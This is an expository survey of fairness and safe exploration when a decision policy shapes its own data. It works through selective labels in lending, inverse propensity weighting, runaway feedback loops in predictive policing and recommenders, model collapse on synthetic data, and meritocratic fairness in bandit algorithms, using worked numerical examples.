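# Safe exploration and fairness when a policy's decisions shape its future data

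## What it means for a policy to shape its own data

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals base many decisions about people on statistical models, and they retrain those models on the results of earlier decisions. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. The refusal may also change the person's finances and therefore their next application. Researchers working on safe exploration and on fairness in sequential decisions study what a decision-maker can learn and guarantee when its own choices produce its data. They draw on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on algorithmic fairness, which developed through work on prediction from fixed datasets.

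### A bank and two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of people, A and B. The bank sees some features of each applicant, such as income and credit history, and approves or denies the loan. An approved applicant later repays or defaults. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) uses almost this set-up. In that paper, a repaid loan earns the bank 1 − c, a default costs it c, and a denial earns nothing, so the bank breaks even on average when it lends to people who repay with probability c. If c is 0.75, lending to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying earns the bank 0.05 on average, and lending to one with a 50% chance loses it 0.25.

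A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each decision for each person. In the bank's case, x is everything the bank records about an applicant, including their group, and π(x) is the probability of approval. With a strict credit-score cutoff, π(x) is always 0 or 1. A policy can also be partly random, for example by approving some kind of applicant with probability 1/4. The bank's reward is its profit. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) separates this reward from the benefit that applicants receive, such as the offer of a loan. The bank maximises its profit, subject to a fairness constraint on the applicants' benefit.

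Two standard models differ in how a decision affects the future. In a contextual bandit, the bank sees an applicant's features, takes one action and learns the outcome of that action only. Its action doesn't change the population the next applicant comes from. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action yields a reward and also moves the system to a new state. Reuel and Ma (2024) explain in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that an action in an MDP therefore affects which states and rewards can be reached later. For the bank, the state might be an applicant's credit standing, which a default would damage.

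The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. If V(π) is the expected reward of policy π in one round, and πₜ is the policy in use in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [V(best policy) − V(πₜ)], with t running from 1 to T.

The bank's regret grows by 0.05 each time it denies an 80% applicant and by 0.25 each time it approves a 50% applicant. If regret levels off, the bank is approaching the best policy, and if it keeps rising in a straight line, the bank has settled on a worse one. Where a constraint applies, "best" means best among the policies that satisfy it.

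Exploration means taking an action to learn from its result, rather than because it currently looks best. The bank's figure of 50% is an estimate that might be based on only six old loans. If the estimate is right, approving a few more such people costs the bank an average of 0.25 each. If the estimate is too low, the bank may discover that this group is worth lending to.

Safe exploration adds a condition that must hold during learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) divides learning into episodes and requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a small δ, the expected cost of the policy in use stays within a budget in every episode. The policy may earn low reward while it learns, provided it stays within that budget. This standard is demanding. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement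 learning* that most existing guarantees cover only the finished policy or hold only on average, which offers little protection to a Mars rover that one bad step could wreck. Much of this literature is about robots, but formally the constraint could equally be a cap on the bank's default losses or a limit on how differently it treats groups A and B.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Disparity is the difference between two groups in a chosen average benefit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) defines it as Δ = μ¹ − μ⁰, where each μ is one group's average, and defines a policy as fair if the size of Δ stays below a small tolerance. Fairness criteria differ in which benefit they average and over whom. Demographic parity averages approvals over all applicants, so it requires equal approval rates. Equality of opportunity averages approvals over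 qualified applicants only, so in lending it requires the bank to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the bank approves 500 from A and 100 from B. The approval rates are 0.5 and 0.1, so the disparity under demographic parity is 0.4, which the bank can calculate from its records. Equality of opportunity compares approval rates among only the applicants who would repay, and the bank doesn't know how many of the people it turned away would have repaid. If 80% of the approved applicants in each group repay, that makes 400 people in A and 80 in B, but the same records fit a disparity in either direction. If 600 applicants in A and 400 in B would have repaid, including those turned away, the rates are 0.67 and 0.20, and B is worse off. If 600 in A and only 100 in B would have repaid, the rates are 0.67 and 0.80, and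 A is worse off.

### The first channel: decisions select which outcomes the bank sees

The bank's decisions affect its future data in two ways. They determine which outcomes the bank observes, and they change the applicants themselves. Zhang and Liu (2020) use the same distinction to organize their survey, *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*. The two effects usually occur together, but they cause different harms and need different remedies.

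The first channel is called selective labels, where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible outcomes in lending. The bank can lend to someone who repays or to someone who defaults, and it can turn away someone who would have repaid or someone who would have defaulted. The bank observes repayment or default only when it lends, so it can't tell which of the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

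Kilbertus and colleagues give the distribution of the data that a policy lets through, which they call the distribution *induced* by the policy:

P(x, y | approved) ∝ P(y | x) × π(x) × P(x).

Here P(x) is how common applicants of type x are, P(y | x) is how likely they are to repay (y = 1) or default (y = 0), and π(x) is the probability that the policy gives them a loan. The policy affects only the middle factor, so the people of a given type who got loans are a representative sample of that type, but the mix of types is distorted. Types with a low π(x) are scarce in the data, and types with π(x) = 0 are missing.

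The bank's decisions leave P(y | x) unchanged if it recorded everything that influenced them, but it often hasn't. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions loan officers who reject people by hand over a court judgment that isn't an input to the scoring model. Approved applicants then differ from denied ones even when their recorded features match, so P(y | x) among approved applicants no longer equals P(y | x) among all applicants.

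Having less data on one group can be enough to make a bank treat it worse. In the earlier example, the bank approved 500 people in A and 100 in B. Suppose the true repayment rate among those approved is 0.8 in both groups. The standard error of an estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.018 for A and 0.040 for B, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.84 for A and from 0.72 to 0.88 for B. The bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.75. If it lent only where it was confident of a profit, it would keep lending to A and stop lending to B, even though approved applicants in the two groups repay equally well. It would then collect no more data on B. To reduce B's standard error to 0.020, it would need 400 loans instead of 100. These intervals also describe only the kinds of people the bank already approves, so they give no information about the 500 people it denied in A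 or the 900 in B.

Measurements of the selection effect are rare because a lender has to approve people at random to get them. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, a company that made micro-loans in Spain. Of 39,579 loans that Monedo approved normally, 39% went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of delinquency. Of 1,967 that it approved at random, 66% did. The 66% rate doesn't quite fit the rest of the dataset, which has only 18,047 rejected applications. Even if every one of those applicants had defaulted, the overall rate would be about 58%. The paper elsewhere gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%, and at those rates an overall rate of 66% is possible if between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. The dataset probably holds too few rejections, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

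None of this requires the population to change. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with a toy population in which everybody would repay. Nine in ten people have a feature equal to −1 and the rest have +1, and a simple model scores them by multiplying the feature by a weight that cannot go below zero. If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero and the model would treat all applicants alike. But if the weight starts at any positive value, the bank approves only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The model then gives the other nine-tenths of the population the lowest chance of repayment it can express, even though they would all repay too. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a single round of retraining on approved applicants can go as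 wrong as the model allows.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The standard correction for selective labels is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each observed outcome by the inverse of its probability of being observed. If the bank approves one in four applicants of some type, each approved applicant of that type counts four times, once for themselves and three times for the similar applicants the bank rejected.

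Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves all 200 applicants with long credit histories, and 180 repay. It approves a random quarter of the 800 with short histories, and 120 of those 200 repay. The raw repayment rate among approved applicants is 300 out of 400, or 0.75. Weighting each approved short-history applicant by four gives 180 + 4 × 120 = 660 out of 1,000, or 0.66, which is the rate the bank would expect if it lent to everyone. Kilbertus and colleagues apply the same weights to the bank's profit and to each group's average benefit, so the bank can use data gathered under one policy to evaluate another.

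The method is unreliable when the bank approves very few applicants of some kind. If the bank had approved one in a hundred of the short-history applicants, eight loans would have represented 800 people, and a single default would have moved the estimate by ten percentage points. If it had approved none, there would have been no loans to reweight. Inverse propensity weighting therefore needs a policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, which Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy. It also needs accurate approval probabilities, so it would fail too when loan officers act on the court judgments they never record.

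### The second channel: decisions change the applicants

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model the second channel through credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. If repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100 (invented figures), a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds and lowers it for anyone whose chance is lower. The policy's effect on a group's average score is the sum of these expected changes over the group's approved borrowers, divided by the number of people in the group. The model assumes that denied applicants' scores stay the same on average.

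Wen and colleagues allow that denial may also do harm, since a person refused by the bank may turn to a more expensive lender. They describe an applicant by two numbers, α and β, which behave like counts of past repayments and past defaults, so the expected chance of repayment is α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α, a default adds 1 to β, and a denial adds some amount τ to β. Take an applicant at α = 8 and β = 2, with an expected repayment rate of 0.80, and let τ be 1. One denial lowers the rate to 8/11, or about 0.73. Our hypothetical bank breaks even at 0.75, so it was wrong to refuse this person the first time but would be right to refuse them the second time. Wen and colleagues assume a value of τ for their simulations, but its real size is an empirical question.

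Applicants can also change their features deliberately. Someone who learns how the bank scores applications may pay off debts and become a better risk, which changes x but leaves P(y | x) the same. Or they may make the application look better without becoming more likely to repay, so the old relation between features and repayment no longer holds. The bank sees the same improved features in both cases, at least until the loans fall due.

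*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts such effects by the part of the decision process they affect. Its "ML model" loop is selective labels, where only approvals add rows to the training data. The other four loops mostly belong to the second channel. Low approval rates can discourage members of a group from applying. A decision can change a person's real circumstances, or only a recorded feature such as the credit score. It can even change the outcome it was meant to predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and the extra cost causes the default. Several of these loops can operate at once, and in some of them each round's errors make the next round's errors larger.

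### Why a constraint fitted to a fixed dataset misses both

Much work on fair machine learning takes a dataset as given and looks for the most accurate model whose disparity on that dataset stays under a limit. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this static fairness and observe that it often assumes a constant environment. For the bank, this means assuming that the people in the dataset are representative of the people who apply, and that they will still be representative once the new policy is in force.

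Selective labels undermine the first assumption. Suppose the 1,000 applicants above are group B, and the bank is considering a simpler rule that approves only people with long credit histories. Its dataset contains 300 people from B who repaid, and 180 of them have long histories, so the rule seems to reach 60% of B's good borrowers. But it reaches only 27% of the 660 good borrowers in the full group. If the bank used to approve everyone in group A, and the rule reaches 60% of good borrowers there, then equality of opportunity holds exactly on the dataset while the true disparity is 0.33. Reweighting would correct the error in this case, because the bank knows its approval probabilities and none of them is zero. Lenders who don't reweight can expect misleading results. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that tests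 of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresent both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

The second assumption can fail even when the bank knows everyone's outcome. A cutoff chosen to equalise the groups this year changes their credit scores, so next year the bank applies the same cutoff to a different population. The bank could refit the constraint each year, but each refit would still ignore how the new cutoff will affect the current applicants.

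Researchers disagree about what the bank should do instead. Some want it never to give a weaker applicant a better chance than a stronger one, even while it is still learning which is which. Others would let it experiment only where it can certify in advance, from what it already knows, that it won't violate any constraint. A third group wants the bank to approve some of the people it would otherwise reject, citing proofs that cautious rules can keep repeating their early mistakes. Others would judge the policy by the populations it produces over many rounds of lending.

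## How feedback loops entrench errors about groups

When a bank misjudges a group of applicants, the error affects which data the bank later receives, so it can be corrected very slowly or not at all. Researchers have studied similar feedback loops when police patrol where they found crime before, when badly served users leave a service, and when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Most of the results are theorems and simulations. Some of the simulations start from real crime records or surveys, but the feedback itself is still simulated.

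### Patrols find crime where they go

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the process as an urn of coloured balls. In their simplest version, a police department has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, coloured by district. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If there are a records from A and b from B, the officer goes to A with probability a/(a + b). A visit to A turns up a crime with probability p, and a visit to B with probability q. Each crime the officer finds adds a ball of that district's colour, and the district without a visit adds nothing. The next new record therefore comes from A with probability

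P(next record is from A) = a·p / (a·p + b·q).

Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, but the urn model doesn't produce that result. If the two districts have equal crime, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime gets 100% of patrols in the limit. For example, if the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B gets 100% in the limit when it should get 52%.

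A short run at those rates can look quite different. Suppose each district starts with two records and the officer's first three finds all happen to be in A.

| Finds so far | Records in A | Records in B | Chance the officer goes to A | Chance the next find is in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 65% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 71% | 69% |

This run has a probability of about 18% and takes about a month. By the end, A gets 71% of the patrols even though B has more crime.

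In theory B still wins, but very slowly. If A and B start with two records each and the counts follow their average course, the ratio of B's records to A's grows only as the eleventh root of the growth in B's records. Doubling the ratio requires B's records to multiply by 2,048, which takes one officer about 160 years. Getting B to 90% of patrols takes over a billion years. A force with a hundred patrols a day could double the ratio in under two years but would still need millions of years to reach 90%. So when crime rates are this close, the starting records and early luck decide where the patrols go, and the limit theorem has little practical relevance.

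Runaway feedback is much faster when crime rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. They set daily drug crime at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents, based on estimates of drug use, and gave each old record a 1% chance of deletion each day. This keeps the totals small, so each newly recorded incident shifts patrols more. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier district's share of patrols approached 100%, although a share proportionate to its drug crime would have been 56.7%. The starting counts came from police records, but everything after them was simulated. The paper's abstract says such loops have been "empirically shown" in predictive policing systems, but it relies for evidence on an earlier simulation, in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the PredPol software on Oakland data.

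The simple urn leaves out crimes that residents report, which reach the records wherever the officer goes. When Ensign and colleagues add them, the loop becomes much weaker. If reports follow true crime rates and count as much as the officer's finds, then at crime rates of 10% and 11%, B's long-run share is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. In the Oakland example, the busier district gets about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. The error doesn't vanish, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but it is small on these numbers. Their assumption that reports follow true crime rates matters more. They note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and patrols could also affect how much residents report.

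Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers find. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. With the numbers in the table's last row, the department would keep 2/7 of the records from A and 5/7 of those from B. On an average day it would add 5/7 × 0.10 × 2/7 = 0.0204 records from A and 2/7 × 0.11 × 5/7 = 0.0224 from B, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11. The method is a version of inverse propensity weighting that discards records at random instead of weighting them, and a department can apply it to the data without altering the software. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, patrol shares with the correction fluctuated widely around the right value. One drawback is that the department loses data, discarding 82% of new records if the officer spends nine days in ten in one district.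 The correction also can't help if officers detect crime more readily in one district than in the other, because the urn then converges to the rates of detection.

Pagan and colleagues classify policing as an "ML model" feedback loop, like selective labels in lending. They link this type of loop to representation bias, in which the data no longer resemble the population.

### Badly served users leave

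Representation bias also arises when people stop using a system. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of speech recognisers, which make more errors on minority accents. Users who get poor results may give up, leaving the company with less speech from people like them when it retrains. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling loop because it changes who uses the system.

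Hashimoto and colleagues describe the number of users in group k by

Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here Rₖ is the group's average error in round t, ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as error rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each round the company retrains its model to minimise the average error over all current users, so a group's weight in training is its share of users.

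In one of their examples, the model is a single number. Half the users want it to be −1 and half want +1, and a user's error is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want. The fraction of users who stay each round is e to the power of minus the error. While the groups are equal in size, the number with the lowest average error is 0, so everyone has an error of 1 and 37% of users stay. With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, both groups hold steady at 1,582 users. If one group has 100 extra users by chance, the model's number moves slightly towards what that group wants, so more of its users stay and more of the others leave. The gap grows by a factor of 3/e, about 1.10, in each round, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds while it is small. Eventually the model gives the larger group exactly what it wants. The smaller group then has an error of 4 and loses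 98% of its users every round, and only newcomers keep it from disappearing.

Some such systems are stable. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a stability condition that weighs how sharply the groups' needs conflict against how retention responds to error. If users in the example react twice as strongly, the fraction who stay is e to the power of minus twice the error. At the balanced point, only 14% of users now stay, and a small gap shrinks by about a third each round. Most users are then newcomers, who restore the balance because they arrive in equal numbers from each group. Rapid turnover can therefore protect a minority if its members keep arriving.

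Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation to protect a minority more reliably. The company trains the model to do as well as possible under the worst reweighting of its users within a set distance of the actual mix. The distance is a chi-squared divergence of at most (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest share of users that any group might have. If α is 0.2, the limit is 16. The permitted reweightings include putting all the weight on any one group with a share of at least α, so no such group can have an average error above the worst-case figure. In practice, the training ignores users whose error is below a threshold and penalises the square of the amount by which other users' errors exceed it. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

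Suppose 90 users want −1 and 10 want +1. Minimizing the average squared error gives −0.8, with an error of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. Minimizing the worst-case error gives 0, with an error of 1 for everyone. This raises the average error from 0.36 to 1, and only the majority is worse off.

The guarantee over time depends on several assumptions. Lower error must make users more likely to stay, and each group's share must exceed α among both current users and newcomers. The worst-case error must also stay below a limit that depends on the retention function, which the company probably doesn't know. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this last condition is hard to verify. The method also gives extra weight to users with high errors who may be outliers or attackers feeding in bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, since the worst-off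 users it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

In a simulated classification task, ordinary training served both groups well for about 300 rounds, and then the minority's accuracy collapsed in most runs. Worst-case training held accuracy at about 80%. The closest evidence to a field test comes from an autocomplete experiment with 1,000 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers gave workers tweets in either African-American or Standard American English to retype, and asked whether they would keep using the system. Among workers given African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised the estimated retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85. However, the workers only stated their intentions, the researchers had assigned them a dialect, and the changes over later rounds were simulated. Hashimoto and colleagues write that others have observed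 feedback loops in policing and credit markets, but they cite the same working paper for both, and it is about credit markets.

### Recommender systems: when loops run away and when they settle

Recommender systems choose what a platform shows each user, and several feedback loops can operate in them at once. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) work through simple simulated cases, two of them adapted from Pagan and colleagues. These cases help show which conditions make a loop run away, but they can't show how often real platforms meet those conditions.

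A feedback loop can shrink a group when users who get no recommendation leave. In one example, a platform has 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups, and a new user replaces each one who leaves. Members of one group have a 50% chance of a recommendation, and members of the other have a 40% chance. New users join each group in proportion to its current size, perhaps because people follow their friends. The group with the lower chance then shrinks to a small fraction of the platform. This outcome depends on how newcomers are divided. If half of them joined each group, the same departure rates would leave the group with the lower chance at about 45% of users. In the original simulation by Pagan and colleagues, one group fell from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at that size, because the remaining users were interested enough to keep getting recommendations.

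In another case, a platform's content changes its users' opinions. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and seeing content r moves it to (1 − α)x + αr. If the platform always shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, small differences in opinion become extreme. With α at 0.1, users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after 20 rounds. Pagan and colleagues call this an individual loop because it changes the people themselves, and they link it to historical bias. The data are accurate, but they describe people whom earlier decisions have changed.

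De Pasquale and colleagues show that opinions stay away from the extremes if the platform picks some of the content at random (20% in their case). But under their update rule, the two groups still move far apart. Users with opinions above 0.5 drift towards an average of 0.9 and those below it towards 0.1, unless chance carries them across the midpoint. The groups start with average opinions of 0.6 and 0.4, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 0.8. A larger random share would make the gap smaller, but in this model it also reduces engagement.

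Creators can leave as well. In a third case, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. A niche creator has a relevance of 0.9 to the small group. If the platform matches every user to their favourite creator, this one gets only 4.8% of all recommendations. Creators tend to quit when their exposure falls below 10%, so the niche creator almost certainly leaves, and the small group's best remaining option has a relevance of 0.2. If the group had 30 members, the creator's exposure would be 13% and they would probably stay. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum exposure would also prevent the loss, but it would force the platform to promote a third creator whom hardly anybody likes. De Pasquale and colleagues get a better result by setting each creator's minimum in proportion to their relevance to users.

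A feedback loop can even remove a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the platform updated its estimates from users' clicks, the error disappeared within 50,000 steps. They class this as a feature loop, which changes what the system records about people. This correction worked because each new record was accurate and was used to update the wrong estimate. In the urn model of policing, a district that gets few patrols produces few records that could correct the error.

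### Models trained on earlier models' output

Developers who collect training data from the internet increasingly pick up text, images and labels that earlier models produced. Like the policing loop, this loop acts on the training data, but the records themselves may be wrong, whereas a police record at least refers to a real crime. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated this loop with image datasets in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In one set-up, each new classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. In another, each new image generator also learned from images the previous generator had made.

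The experiments used two sets of digit images, coloured to create an artificial majority and minority, and two sets of photographs of faces. Over 40 generations of classifiers, accuracy on the digits fell by 10–15%. On one of the digit sets, the gaps between groups in approval-type decisions and in error rates each rose by about 0.2. With generators in the chain, the minority's share of the images in one set of faces fell to zero within ten generations. However, the classifiers for those faces were poor from the start because the first generator already misrepresented the photographs.

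Developers could easily miss the decline because it showed up only in a comparison with the original data. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against labels from the one before it, they found nearly 100% accuracy and almost no gap in error rates between groups. Mixing in 50% real data slowed the decline considerably. Balancing each training batch across every combination of group and label also helped in most of the classifier chains, but it worked less consistently once the generators had begun to degrade. Wyllie and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the preceding models.

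*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) finds that such a loop is more stable when humans label a larger share of the data and when the model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. Suppose 60% of the people in a set of kitchen photographs are women, and the model can't tell anyone's gender from the pictures. If it always outputs the likelier label, every label it adds to the next dataset is "woman", and the share labelled "woman" rises above 60%. If it outputs "woman" 60% of the time, the share stays about the same.

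In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies it had generated. They scored the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised a person's profession. When the model generated biographies by completing the openings of real ones, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, but by then the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had dropped from 42% to 25%.

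Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. Their best evidence comes from runs that used new synthetic data each round without carrying over the previous round's training. In those runs, the bias score rose to between 17.9 and 18.9 by the fifth round, while MMLU accuracy fell only to 37–39%. They also report that the model got better at predicting text, but this is weak evidence of preserved ability because they measured it on each round's own synthetic training data. They tested only one dataset and one very small model, and larger models may behave differently. Other studies they cite found that keeping enough human-written data can prevent or limit the general decline in quality.

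*Data Feedback Loops* reports that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their deployed translation system because they worried that it would train on its own translations. The example doesn't show how large the effect of that training would have been without the watermarks.

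## The case for fair treatment at every step of learning

A bank that learns from its own loans makes many of its mistakes early. In three papers from 2016 and 2017, beginning with *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that people judged during this period deserve the same protection as people judged later. The learning period may be long, and a bank that keeps retraining its model never leaves it. In the follow-up *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) also point out that an algorithm's unfair decisions can become vanishingly rare while the number of people it has mistreated grows large. They count a person as mistreated if a less qualified applicant succeeds in a round in which that person fails. At a rate of one such case per thousand applications, a million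 applications would include a thousand cases of mistreatment.

### Never favouring a worse applicant

In the simplest model in *Fairness in Learning*, one applicant from each of k groups arrives in every round, and the bank lends to exactly one of them. Bandit researchers call each option an arm, after the lever of a slot machine. Arm i has an unknown average reward μᵢ, and πₜ(i) is the probability that the bank picks it in round t. The algorithm satisfies meritocratic fairness if, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every round and every pair of arms,

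πₜ(i) > πₜ(j) only if μᵢ > μⱼ.

Two equally good arms must therefore get equal chances. If a bank knew all the averages, it could satisfy the rule without losing any reward by always picking the best arm, but this is difficult because it has to learn them.

Ordinary algorithms learn quickly by breaking the rule. A common one, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), picks the arm whose average could plausibly be highest. Suppose the bank estimates the repayment rate at 0.80 ± 0.02 for group A and 0.75 ± 0.10 for group B. UCB picks B because its upper bound is 0.85 and A's is 0.82. This is a good way to learn about B, but it's unfair to A's applicant if B is actually worse, just as picking A would be unfair to B's applicant if B is actually better. While the intervals overlap, the bank can be sure of obeying the rule only if it gives both applicants the same chance.

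The algorithm in *Fairness in Learning*, FairBandits, applies this reasoning to every pair of arms. Two arms are linked if their confidence intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In each round, the algorithm finds the arm with the highest upper bound and picks with equal probability among all the arms chained to it. It permanently removes all other arms.

Chaining can force the bank to treat two groups alike even when it knows that one is better. Suppose the estimates are 0.80 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.60 for C, each with a margin of 0.06. The intervals for A (0.74 to 0.86) and C (0.54 to 0.66) don't overlap, but both overlap with B's (0.64 to 0.76), so each group gets a one-in-three chance. If the bank gave A a better chance than C, it would have to favour A over B, or B over C, and the two groups in either pair might be equally good.

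With B in between, the bank can separate A from C only once the margin falls below 0.05 instead of 0.10, which takes four times as many loans per group.

### Why useful regret takes about k³ rounds

More groups can make longer chains. Joseph and colleagues prove that, with k groups, FairBandits' regret after T rounds is at most of order √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bounds the average loss per round at order √(k³/T), which becomes small only when T is well above k³. For an ordinary algorithm, the bound is √(k/T), which becomes small once T is well above k. Up to constant factors, these thresholds are 1,000 and 10 rounds with 10 groups, and 125,000 and 50 rounds with 50 groups.

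No fair algorithm can do better in the worst case. The proof uses k arms whose possible average rewards run from about 1/3 to 2/3 in steps of 1/(3k). A coin flip sets each arm's average to one of two adjacent values, and neighbouring arms have one of these values in common, so their averages are equal with probability 1/4. Until the algorithm can tell which of the two values some arm has, it must choose each arm with the same probability as its neighbours, and therefore as every other arm. Distinguishing two averages that differ by 1/(3k) takes on the order of k² observations of an arm, so with its choices spread over k arms, the algorithm needs about k³ rounds. During those rounds its average reward is about 1/2, while the best arm's is at least 2/3.

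The ladder is the hardest case. If one group averaged 0.9 and all the others 0.5, the chain would break once the margins fell below 0.2, and the number of rounds needed would grow roughly in proportion to k.

### When applicants have features

In the contextual version of the problem, each group has its own unknown function that maps an applicant's features to expected reward. The rule now compares individuals, so a group with fewer creditworthy members may receive fewer loans, but the bank may not favour anyone over an applicant who is at least as good a risk.

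How much performance a learner gives up to be fair depends on how easily it can detect when its predictions may be inaccurate. In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a learner must either predict a value accurately or answer "I don't know", and researchers measure a problem's difficulty by how often the learner may have to give that answer. Joseph and colleagues show how to turn such learners into a fair algorithm. The bank runs one learner per group and picks among all the applicants at random whenever any learner answers "I don't know". Otherwise, it chains the predictions as before.

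The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a fair algorithm has to choose between an applicant of unknown value and a benchmark, which is set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on in turn. If it is more likely to choose the applicant when the benchmark is 0.5, but less likely when the benchmark is 0.7, the applicant's value must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If it is equally likely to choose either one at several benchmark values, it hasn't learned the applicant's value accurately. A fair algorithm with low regret must therefore have learned accurate values for the people it compares, whereas an ordinary algorithm only needs to find good choices.

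For some problems, a learner can gain this extra knowledge in a practical number of rounds. If expected reward is a linear function of d features, the first paper's bound becomes useful after about d³k⁶ rounds, and the follow-up reduces this to d²k⁴. With 10 features and 5 groups, the number of rounds falls from about 16 million to 62,500, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

In some problems, requiring fairness at every step greatly increases worst-case regret. Suppose people repay exactly when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. An ordinary algorithm can start by assuming that all d recorded features are on the list, then remove one whenever somebody without it repays. Its regret grows only in proportion to d. Meanwhile, though, it rejects some good applicants while approving others who are no better, which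 the fairness rule forbids. Applicants can arrive in an order in which past outcomes never determine whether the next one will repay, so a fair algorithm's worst-case regret grows in proportion to 2^d, doubling with each extra feature.

Requiring the bank to choose exactly one applicant also makes applicants compete with each other, which isn't the case at many lenders. The follow-up lets the bank approve several applicants per round, or any number. With no limit, its algorithm approves everyone who is chained to an applicant with a chance of being profitable, so with high probability every profitable applicant gets a loan. The bank loses money on the resulting defaults, but in the linear case its regret still grows only as dk²√T.

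In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) find that fairness adds much less regret under more favourable conditions. They consider a video platform that decides which creator to show each viewer. They assume that viewers come independently from a fixed population, that near-ties between creators are rare, and that every creator is clearly the best choice for some share of viewers. With linear rewards, fairness then raises the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee over T rounds from order log T to order log² T, a factor of about 14 at a million rounds, up to constants. They also prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this increase, because the platform has to keep randomising among creators it can't yet rank.

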